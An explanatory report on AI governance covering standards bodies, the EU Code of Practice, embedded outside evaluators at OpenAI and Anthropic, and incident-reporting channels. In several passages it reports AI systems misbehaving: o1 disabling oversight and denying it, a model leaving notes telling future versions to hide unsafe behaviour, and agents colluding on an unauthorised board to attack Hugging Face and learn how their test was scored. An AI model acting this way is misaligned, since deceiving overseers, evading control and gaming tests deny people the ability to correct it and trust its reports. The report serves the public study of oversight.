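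The two committees' aims clashed over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organisation should manage its AI work. An expert who sat on both committees said that American technology companies had pushed JTC 21 to adopt it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the text at SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the quality management standard. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year. Some participants suspected that large companies welcomed the delays because they preferred to keep standard-setting at the international level. This is unconfirmed, but delay could allow companies to block a standard without winning a vote.

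The dispute was about the meaning of risk. In ISO/IEC 42001, risk means risk to the organisation, whereas in the AI Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the same expert, the ISO definition would have let a company balance human rights against its profits. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable. JTC 21's experts agreed to go through it line by line, keep what fitted and depart from the rest. The committee's work on the subject led to EN 18286.

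The companies that supplied the early text influenced the debate, but they did not get the standard they reportedly wanted. The Commission could compare their text with a law and reject it. SC 42 had no such outside check, and the expert said nobody there challenged the definition until the question came up in Europe.

### The EU Code of Practice

For general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers build, the AI Act relies on a Code of Practice instead of harmonised standards. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show they comply with the Act.

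The Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft the Code, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. They began in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants gave feedback through plenary sessions and workshops, as Euronews (2025) reported. The experts chaired four working groups and revised the draft after collecting comments, publishing versions in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The March version started the last round, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The final Code followed in July.

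Model providers also had workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs that the other participants did not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* that large technology companies had used their position to weaken the text. It investigated with LobbyControl, another campaign organisation, and relied on interviews and lobbying papers. In one confidential paper, Meta called the draft "regulatory overreach". In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

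The two campaign groups also objected to the consultancies the Commission chose to support the drafting. They prepared a complaint to the Ombudsman alleging that these firms had conflicts of interest, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025). A consultancy that organises the process may have less power than a chair who writes the text, but it can still affect the outcome by summarising comments or planning meetings.

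In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published by the European Commission, the chairs listed the provider workshops, a survey and the working group meetings as sources of feedback, and said that comments had led to substantial changes. Bengio and Nuria Oliver, who also chaired a working group, had earlier argued that providers would have to mitigate risks they were "uniquely placed to address". This is a good reason for the chairs to question providers closely, but it does not explain why others could not attend the workshops.

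It is easier to establish that providers had extra access than to show what they gained from it. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) objected that the third draft had moved fundamental rights into a list of risks that providers could consider but did not have to select. That change suited the companies and may have resulted from their extra access, but the chairs may have had other reasons for it.

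Some critics saw the opposite bias. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, described the working groups as led by members of civil society and the Code as overly prescriptive. Complaints from both sides do not show that the chairs struck a fair balance, since each side had an interest in claiming that it was losing.

Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, said that legislators had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final code, while model providers had "obtained important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The companies had leverage regardless of what happened in the workshops, because a voluntary code would have had little effect if leading developers had refused to sign it.

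### What the developers' association publishes

The Frontier Model Forum makes no claim to set binding standards. It writes technical reports that describe what its member companies do or are considering, and these give evaluators and governments a vocabulary for their own rules. Its August 2025 report, the fourth in a series on safety frameworks, divides outside assessments by purpose:

- *Confirmation* checks the developer's own work. Assessors may rerun its tests, examine whether the tests measure the right thing, or review the reasoning from results to a claim of safety.
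- *Robustness* testing uses methods that the assessor chooses, including attempts to get around a model's safeguards.
- *Supplementation* gives the developer expertise or staff that it lacks, for example in biosecurity.

These distinctions are useful because people often call all such work "independent evaluation". An assessor who supplements a company's team may do excellent work without checking any of the company's claims. A replication can show that the company reported its results correctly but miss a danger that the original tests did not cover.

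The report also describes what can go wrong. A knowledge test on pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. The Forum warns reviewers about developers who treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. It also notes that documents describe how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they perform under stress.

However, the Forum lets its members make the decisions that matter most to an outside check, including when to bring in an assessor and how deep the assessment should go. The report suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous capability threshold. But the developer sets that threshold and usually runs the tests that measure how close its model is to it. If those tests underestimate the model's capabilities, the developer may order less outside scrutiny than the model needs.

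The Forum invites expert comment, but outsiders cannot vote on its reports, and it would be unlikely to publish a recommendation that its members strongly opposed. Individual developers also publish guidance. For example, OpenAI has recommended ways to design outside evaluations, hoping to inform "emerging standards in the space".

### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have tried to set terms from their side. Their voluntary standard, AEF-1, deals with the conditions under which they work and leaves the question of how safe a model must be to others. It has conditions of five kinds:

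- *Access*. An evaluator who can use only the public version of a model cannot tell how it would behave without its safeguards.
- *Resources*. Evaluators often get little time and computing power, and may miss a capability that takes longer to draw out.
- *Autonomy*. A developer that controls the methods or conclusions can steer an evaluator away from awkward results.
- *Disclosure*. Readers who know an evaluator's working terms and conflicts of interest can judge how much weight to give the findings.
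- *Equity*. An evaluator who owns shares in a developer has a financial reason to want a good result.

Together these cover much of what the Forum's report leaves to the developer's discretion. But no public authority backs AEF-1. A developer can refuse the access or time that an evaluator asks for, and the evaluator must then turn down the work or accept worse terms and disclose them. Disclosure still has some value, because a reader who learns that a test lasted three days can discount a reassuring result. Evaluators also have their own interest in the rules, since they would gain influence, and in some cases income, from rules that gave them more access and time.

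| Route | Who holds the pen | Who can block | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | Experts from national bodies, many of them company employees | National bodies, by vote | Participants or their employers |
| JTC 21 | Experts in working groups | National bodies, by vote; the Commission, by refusing citation | Participants or their employers, with EU grants for some groups |
| EU Code of Practice | Thirteen experts whom the Commission appointed | The Commission; companies can decline to sign | The Commission, for drafting support; participants, for their own time |
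| Frontier Model Forum reports | The Forum and its member companies | Member companies | Member companies |
| AEF-1 | Evaluators | Nobody formally, but developers can refuse the conditions | Evaluators, who bear the cost of making the disclosures |

### How much say should companies have?

The Commission told the Ombudsman that companies should participate because turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and because companies are the main users of those specifications. The Forum's report supports the point about expertise with examples such as how small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter a model's test results. People who test these models every day are likely to notice such details first, and a standard that ignored them could produce meaningless scores.

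But expertise in testing does not qualify a company to decide how much risk other people should accept. The AI Act requires that the risk remaining in a high-risk system be "acceptable", and somebody has to decide how much bias or how many errors that allows. Standards committees tend to avoid the question by specifying a process, which in practice leaves the company to judge what is safe enough. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, acknowledged that specifying a process makes it harder to enforce an outcome. Shrishak gave the example of a company that takes every required step to find and reduce bias in its data, complies with the law, and still sells a system that discriminates.

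So the case for giving companies a say is strong on methods of measurement and much weaker on acceptable levels of risk. Knowing which experts argued for which choices would help, but this is difficult because JTC 21's code of conduct forbids participants from revealing other participants' identities or employers without consent. In a letter about a *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman wrote that important transparency issues remained and asked what legal means the Commission had to require more transparency.

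Corporate Europe Observatory wants JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that such a rule would exclude AI providers and deprive the committee of their expertise. It is probably right, but the campaigners also made a milder request that would not exclude anyone, which was to publish the experts' employers and the clients of any consultants among them.

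## What do outside evaluators control when they test a developer's models?

Because AEF-1 is voluntary, each evaluator has to negotiate its own terms with each developer. A developer can influence the result of an evaluation by limiting access or time, even if it doesn't edit the report.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives detailed terms for a six-week evaluation due to start in early December 2026. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's offices and examine the company's own alignment tests to learn how well they detect models that deceive or manipulate people or engage in reward hacking (earning a high score by a trick instead of doing the task).

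OpenAI chose Transluce, and each member of the team also needs OpenAI's approval. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but a company could also use them to exclude a researcher who had criticised it, and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

OpenAI and Transluce agreed on the scope, which covers only the alignment tests. Within that scope, OpenAI decides what Transluce can see. It has agreed to show Transluce a handful of models, including at least one it uses only internally, and their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers). Transluce can also read some of the internal tests, many transcripts of past runs and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce can ask for more during the pilot, and OpenAI can refuse. But Transluce will publish what it asked for,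 what it got and how any refusals affected its conclusions, so a refusal could embarrass OpenAI.

A fixed period of six weeks favours the developer, because the evaluator loses testing time whenever it has to wait for files or permission. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, and according to Reuters they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit.

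OpenAI also approves in advance which researchers Transluce can interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Transluce has the most freedom in the analysis, where it can use some of its own tools and tests and decide what the results mean.

OpenAI will receive the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce controls the rest of the text and may tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also get the unredacted findings, so people outside OpenAI's management will see all the evidence, although they still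 belong to the organisation under review.

Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it finds a serious problem in one of them, it can tell the committee but not the public. This is probably the most important restriction in the agreement, since outsiders often know least about a company's newest models.

Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027 but have not settled the details. OpenAI will probably know the pilot's findings before it has to commit to the fuller assessment. OpenAI covers the computing and provides workspace for the pilot, but Transluce takes no payment, so it would lose access rather than income if OpenAI backed out.

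### Testing before 2026

Until recently, companies called in outside evaluators only after training, close to a model's public launch, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. The evaluators had to work in whatever time remained, and fixing a problem that originated in training would have meant delaying the launch.

Evaluators also lacked important evidence. Before OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, Apollo Research found that the model sometimes disabled a mechanism meant to oversee it and then denied doing so. Apollo had no access to o1's chain of thought, so it asked the same model that had given these false denials to summarise its own reasoning. OpenAI warned in its safety report on o1 that these summaries might not be faithful.

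Access had improved somewhat by 2025. OpenAI gave outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). The assessors included METR, Apollo and the British and American government institutes. OpenAI said it reported their findings in its own publications "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI to judge what was relevant.

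In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* described outside assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's safety. According to a summary by the marketing company Stan Ventures, OpenAI said it reviewed drafts only to keep out proprietary or risky information. It also said it paid assessors with money or subsidised computing, but that payment never depended on the result.

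Even extensive testing of a finished model can miss how the developer produced its behaviour. A model might let people shut it down because it is safe, or because its developer trained it to pass that particular test. John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, has said that an evaluator needs employee-level access to tell the difference. Training data and evaluation logs can help, but companies are reluctant to share them.

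### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. He promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said a few days later that they should have "editorial independence". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of organisations control the oversight.

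Anthropic compared embedding outside evaluators to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the comparison was imperfect. The main difference is that an embedded evaluator is at an AI company by invitation, while a bank examiner works for a public authority that can demand documents and return whether or not the bank likes the findings.

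The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed at the end of September, did little to change this. Independent evaluation was one of its four safety measures, but the one-page text did not specify how the reviews should work. A developer could satisfy the Accord with a much weaker arrangement than Altman had promised. When OpenAI announced its evaluators in November, it said the work supported its commitment under the Accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge and took this as a sign that the company was retreating from it.

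Evaluators and other researchers set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter on 18 September. More than 100 people had signed it by that day, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and the number later passed 200. The letter called for evaluators to control their own findings, to have broad access to AI companies and to have protection from retaliation. It also said that an evaluator should not:

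- belong to a frontier developer or be governed by one;
- have other significant commercial business with one;
- accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

The letter does not rule out all payment by developers, so Apollo's practice of charging a market rate could meet its terms. Anthropic announced Faculty as its first embedded evaluator on the day the letter came out. Faculty's position is harder to reconcile with the letter's terms, because Faculty's owner, Accenture, has a separate business promoting Anthropic's tools.

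Protection from retaliation may be the hardest of these conditions to write into a contract. An evaluator could insist that a developer not end an assessment early because of an unwelcome finding, but it would be much harder to prove that a developer had declined to arrange another assessment for the same reason.

### The dispute over editorial control

The pledges left the details to private negotiations, which Reuters reported on in October. Two people familiar with the talks said that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. One of them said the companies had discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have become more flexible with some evaluators, according to one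 person familiar with the matter.

Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

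Reuters' sources were anonymous, and the companies' replies may well have been accurate by the time they gave them. But Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it wanted a veto over new evaluators' reports. Reuters also saw a contract that let a developer stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information. How much this restricts an evaluator depends on what the developer counts as confidential, which could be nearly everything an evaluator embedded in an AI company learns.

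AI developers have real secrets to protect. Technology companies usually forbid their business partners to share confidential information, so it is not unusual for AI developers to ask the same of evaluators. Some secrets also bear on safety. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that METR's unredacted report on the company's pace could have helped others go faster and so worsened the risks that worried METR. In the same post, which ETV Bharat reproduced, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

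These arguments are better reasons for limiting what evaluators publish than for limiting what they see. An evaluator can read training code under a confidentiality agreement without showing it to anyone else. Leaks are still possible, but companies can reduce the risk. Anthropic has separated METR's embedded team from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

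Having a company employee watch the evaluators at work would be more damaging. It might prevent a leak, but staff would probably be less candid with evaluators if a colleague were listening. A ban on working for two developers at once would also have a drawback, because METR and the few other organisations with enough expertise would each have to choose one developer.

### The agreements of late 2026

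Anthropic announced the arrival of six METR employees on 15 October. They have roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share details when the stakes justify it.

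Anthropic has no veto over METR's reports and can require redactions only in categories the two sides agreed on beforehand. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted content. This right is stronger than a general right to mention redactions, because METR can dispute whether they were necessary.

The terms of Anthropic's agreement with Faculty are less clear. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Reuters reported that Anthropic said in September it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report their findings. When Anthropic announced METR's access in October, it said its agreements with other evaluators were at an early stage and gave them narrower access and publication rights.

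OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It said the assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the task, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying this would help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

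METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and change its searches and experiments as it learns more. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that evaluators should ideally have access to code, including training code, and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

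Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models during training. It calls its access to internal models and systems "deep" but does not define the word, and Mother Jones found its terms the vaguest of the four.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff assess risks, incidents and company practices | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams, but excluding customer data, privileged material and model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly |
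| Faculty at Anthropic | Tests models and safeguards | Narrower than METR's; Anthropic was still settling the details in September | Anthropic reserves approval over reports by new evaluators |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert control | Selected models, training records and approved employees | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence |
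| METR at OpenAI | Looks for misaligned behaviour in one large training run; plans a separate test of monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's standard practice is to redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Spends six weeks reviewing alignment tests | A handful of models, their chains of thought and selected internal tests | Transluce controls the text, subject to redactions, but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
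| Goodfire at OpenAI | Studies models' internal workings during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, in Goodfire's words | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers; will also publish some findings |

### Apollo's terms

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation into whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. Apollo calls this subversion. OpenAI had already found an example during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, which began leaving instructions that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

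Apollo will test four claims:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert control.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
4. If a model were reasoning about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

The claims support one another. Good results on the second claim would be reassuring, but Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models can behave differently when they know someone is testing them. Records of ordinary internal use, which bear on the third claim, help with this problem, but a clean record is weak evidence if a model could hide its reasoning, so the third claim depends on the fourth. To test the first claim, Apollo needs to know what OpenAI rewarded during training, which it could not learn from the public version of a model.

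OpenAI has agreed to provide relevant code and data, the ability to query intermediate checkpoints, and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and available reasoning. This access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or would create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

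Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and another on the remaining three claims. Each will describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if that information is the evidence for one of Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding makes OpenAI look bad. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

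Suppose Apollo found that one of OpenAI's rewards had taught a model to conceal its mistakes. OpenAI could not make Apollo remove this conclusion just because it was embarrassing, but it might reasonably regard the design of the reward as a trade secret and ask Apollo to remove the details. Readers would then know what Apollo had concluded but would be unable to check it. A rule about OpenAI's motives is hard to enforce when the same fact is both confidential and unfavourable. Anthropic's agreement with METR handles this a little better because it relies on fixed categories of information, although those categories can still include the most important evidence.

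The rules on talking to employees are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

Apollo also cannot publish information from its discussions with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. For example, if an engineer said that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could check the system's records for a gap and, if it found one, publish the finding without OpenAI's attestation. If Apollo had no access to the records and OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

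One argument for this rule is that a single employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. Another is that a formal statement would commit OpenAI, while a casual remark would not. But employees can be most useful when they contradict the company's official account, and Apollo would then have to find other proof or ask the company to confirm the contradiction. The requirement to report unapproved approaches could also deter someone from raising a concern privately. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

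### Is this "employee-like" access?

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages on Slack. An ordinary employee could follow those discussions and ask a colleague about them without first getting approval.

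Without conversations with employees, evaluators may not know what to ask for. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots". An evaluator with a list of approved documents can check whether they support OpenAI's claims, but it may never learn about a problem that nobody wrote down or that occurred in a different training run. METR's freedom to choose its own searches within one run reduces this risk but does not remove it.

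OpenAI answered that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to staff not on the approved list and could ask the company for statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

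Limited access can be enough to answer a narrow question. Without reading OpenAI's Slack messages, for instance, Transluce could show that the company's alignment tests miss a common kind of deception. A broad conclusion that models are under control is much harder to justify on the same evidence. Apollo's agreement is more open to this objection because its claims cover training, testing and internal use. In December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might not be able to reach a definitive result.

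The agreements still give evaluators more than they had in 2024, when Apollo could not read o1's chain of thought. Mowshowitz welcomed them for this reason and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to act, but he concluded that they did not meet Altman's commitment. The published terms support both judgments. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes much closer to the September pledges, though Anthropic has so far given this access only to METR.

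### Testing by government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American CAISI also test models, and in some respects they have more freedom than private evaluators. They have public funding and can draw on government expertise in weapons and national security. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says the two institutes' work on advanced capabilities and on safeguards against biological misuse led to concrete improvements in OpenAI's systems.

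OpenAI describes these arrangements as partnerships, and government institutes, like private evaluators, need a developer's cooperation to test a model before its release. But a developer would probably find it more awkward to turn away a government institute than a small nonprofit, especially if that government was considering new laws or buying the developer's products.

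## How do intermediaries collect, investigate and share incidents?

Unlike the tests that developers and evaluators plan, incidents happen unexpectedly. Often only the developer knows that one has happened, and it then has to decide whether to tell anyone.

A developer that reports an incident may lose customers, reveal something about an unreleased model to rivals, and give regulators or injured parties evidence against it. Most of the benefit goes to others, because rivals can check their own systems for the same weakness and the public is less likely to suffer a repeat. Every developer would probably gain if they all reported, but each might gain more by staying quiet and learning from the others' reports.

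American airlines faced a similar problem in 1974. That December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

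### How aviation separated reporting from punishment

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to punish most people who used it. Pilots and controllers were still wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA understands aviation but has no power to fine or suspend pilots. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976.

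Anyone who works in aviation can report an unsafe event to NASA. Analysts read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then removes identifying details and sends back the part of the form that carried the reporter's name, stamped with the date. NASA alerts the FAA or others to urgent hazards, adds many reports to a public database and publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons.

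People who file reports get two kinds of protection. FAA rules forbid the agency from using a report as evidence against the person who sent it, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension for anyone who can prove, with the stamped slip, that they reported the event to NASA within ten days. The waiver covers only inadvertent violations by people with a clean record for the previous five years.

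NASA receives around 100,000 aviation safety reports a year and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The FAA pays for the system, even though it is the body that reporters fear. This works because the FAA never sees who sent an ordinary report, and could not use the report against them if it did. Because reports are voluntary, researchers can't use them to calculate how often a type of mistake occurs.

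This system would be difficult to copy for AI. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a few companies train frontier models. A report that hundreds of agents had broken into a platform for sharing AI models would point to OpenAI even without the company's name. Pilots also report their own mistakes to avoid a penalty from the regulator, whereas an engineer at an AI company may be more afraid of being fired by their employer, which a government promise to waive fines would not prevent.

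NASA's role would be easier to reproduce. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, could fill it because it has technical expertise and no power to fine developers.

### Channels for AI incidents

AI has several reporting channels, each of which does part of NASA's job. The Frontier Model Forum, which developers fund and govern, runs the one closest to the companies. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange three types of information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists these as vulnerabilities in models, threats to models and "capabilities of concern". A vulnerability might be a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. Capabilities of concern include skills that could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

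Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and safety protocols, according to its *Progress Update*. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes, such as some biology questions. It keeps the exchanges confidential and has set up legal arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers.

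Companies have more reason to share reports in a closed group, because a member that never contributes risks annoying the companies it learns from, and one that does contribute can do so without alerting its customers. But the Forum's update gives no figures for how many reports members have sent or how many problems they fixed as a result, so outsiders cannot verify the Forum's claim that the exchange is useful.

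The agreement also seems better suited to attacks on models than to attacks by them. The Forum defines a threat as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it. A developer whose agents had escaped from a test could report this under "capabilities of concern", which include model autonomy, but the agreement has no category specifically for loss of control.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection launched in 2020, depends mainly on press reports. Anyone can submit one, and editors review the submissions and group articles about the same event under a single number. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, used the database to count 233 incidents in 2024, so researchers can at least track the number of publicly known incidents. The database's developers also intended it to help engineers learn how products similar to theirs have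 failed.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that uses software to scan news from around the world instead of relying on submissions. The software sorts the events it finds into incidents and hazards, usually several hundred a month. A typical entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has an AI-generated summary, an explanation of why the monitor classified the event as it did, and a warning that the information does not represent the OECD's official views. The monitor covers more countries than volunteers could, but neither collection can record an incident that a company has kept secret.

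In October 2024, MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, launched a scheme that lets organisations submit AI incidents without going public. MITRE shares anonymised versions with a trusted group. It considers organisations for membership when they submit an incident, which gives them a reason to contribute. Ordinary users of AI products don't benefit directly, but they may be safer if members fix the problems they learn about.

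Outside researchers who probe a model for faults risk having the developer close their accounts or threaten legal action. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system of coordinated flaw reports. Researchers would fill in a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct, and developers would promise not to retaliate against those who did. A coordinating centre would pass each report to everyone it concerned, because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models and a researcher may have a contact at only one.

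| Channel | Who may report | What it passes on | Who sees it | Protection for the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Anyone who works in aviation | Unsafe events and near misses | The public, after NASA removes names | Waiver of most FAA penalties |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | Other members | Confidentiality and legal safeguards |
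| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Mostly published accounts of harm or near harm | The public | Little, since most reports are already public |
| OECD monitor | Nobody, because software collects news | News of incidents and hazards | The public | None |
| MITRE's scheme | Organisations | Incidents involving AI systems | A trusted group | Anonymity |
| Coordinated flaw reports (proposed) | Researchers and users | Faults that could cause harm | Affected developers, and later the public | A promise not to retaliate |

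### Duties to report to governments

Governments have added compulsory reporting alongside these voluntary channels. A comparison by the Frontier Model Forum describes incident reporting as usually going one way, from industry to an authority, within a fixed time after the event. Other developers learn from these reports only if the authority shares what it has learned.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European AI Office. The Code of Practice gives the companies that signed it two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

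California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, and the office will publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027.

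The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring and this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A developer could therefore lose control of hundreds of agents that then break into another company, and still argue that it had nothing to report.

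Developers can also brief governments voluntarily. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) suggests topics such as a new capability, an emerging threat or early results from internal red-teaming, and calls for clearer legal protection for companies that share such information. The aviation system is only a partial precedent for this, because the FAA's protection excludes accidents and deliberate violations, and developers might hope for broader terms.

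### How METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack

Incident reports are of limited use if nobody checks them. The best-documented outside investigation of an AI incident followed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and had meant to isolate them from one another. But about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 of those joined the attack, mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

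OpenAI brought in outside investigators while its own inquiry was still under way, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them as a contractor. On 29 July, the two sides agreed on seven questions, covering the agents' actions, reasoning and cooperation, and any attempts to hide what they were doing. METR had already proposed close equivalents of six of them in a general plan for investigating incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

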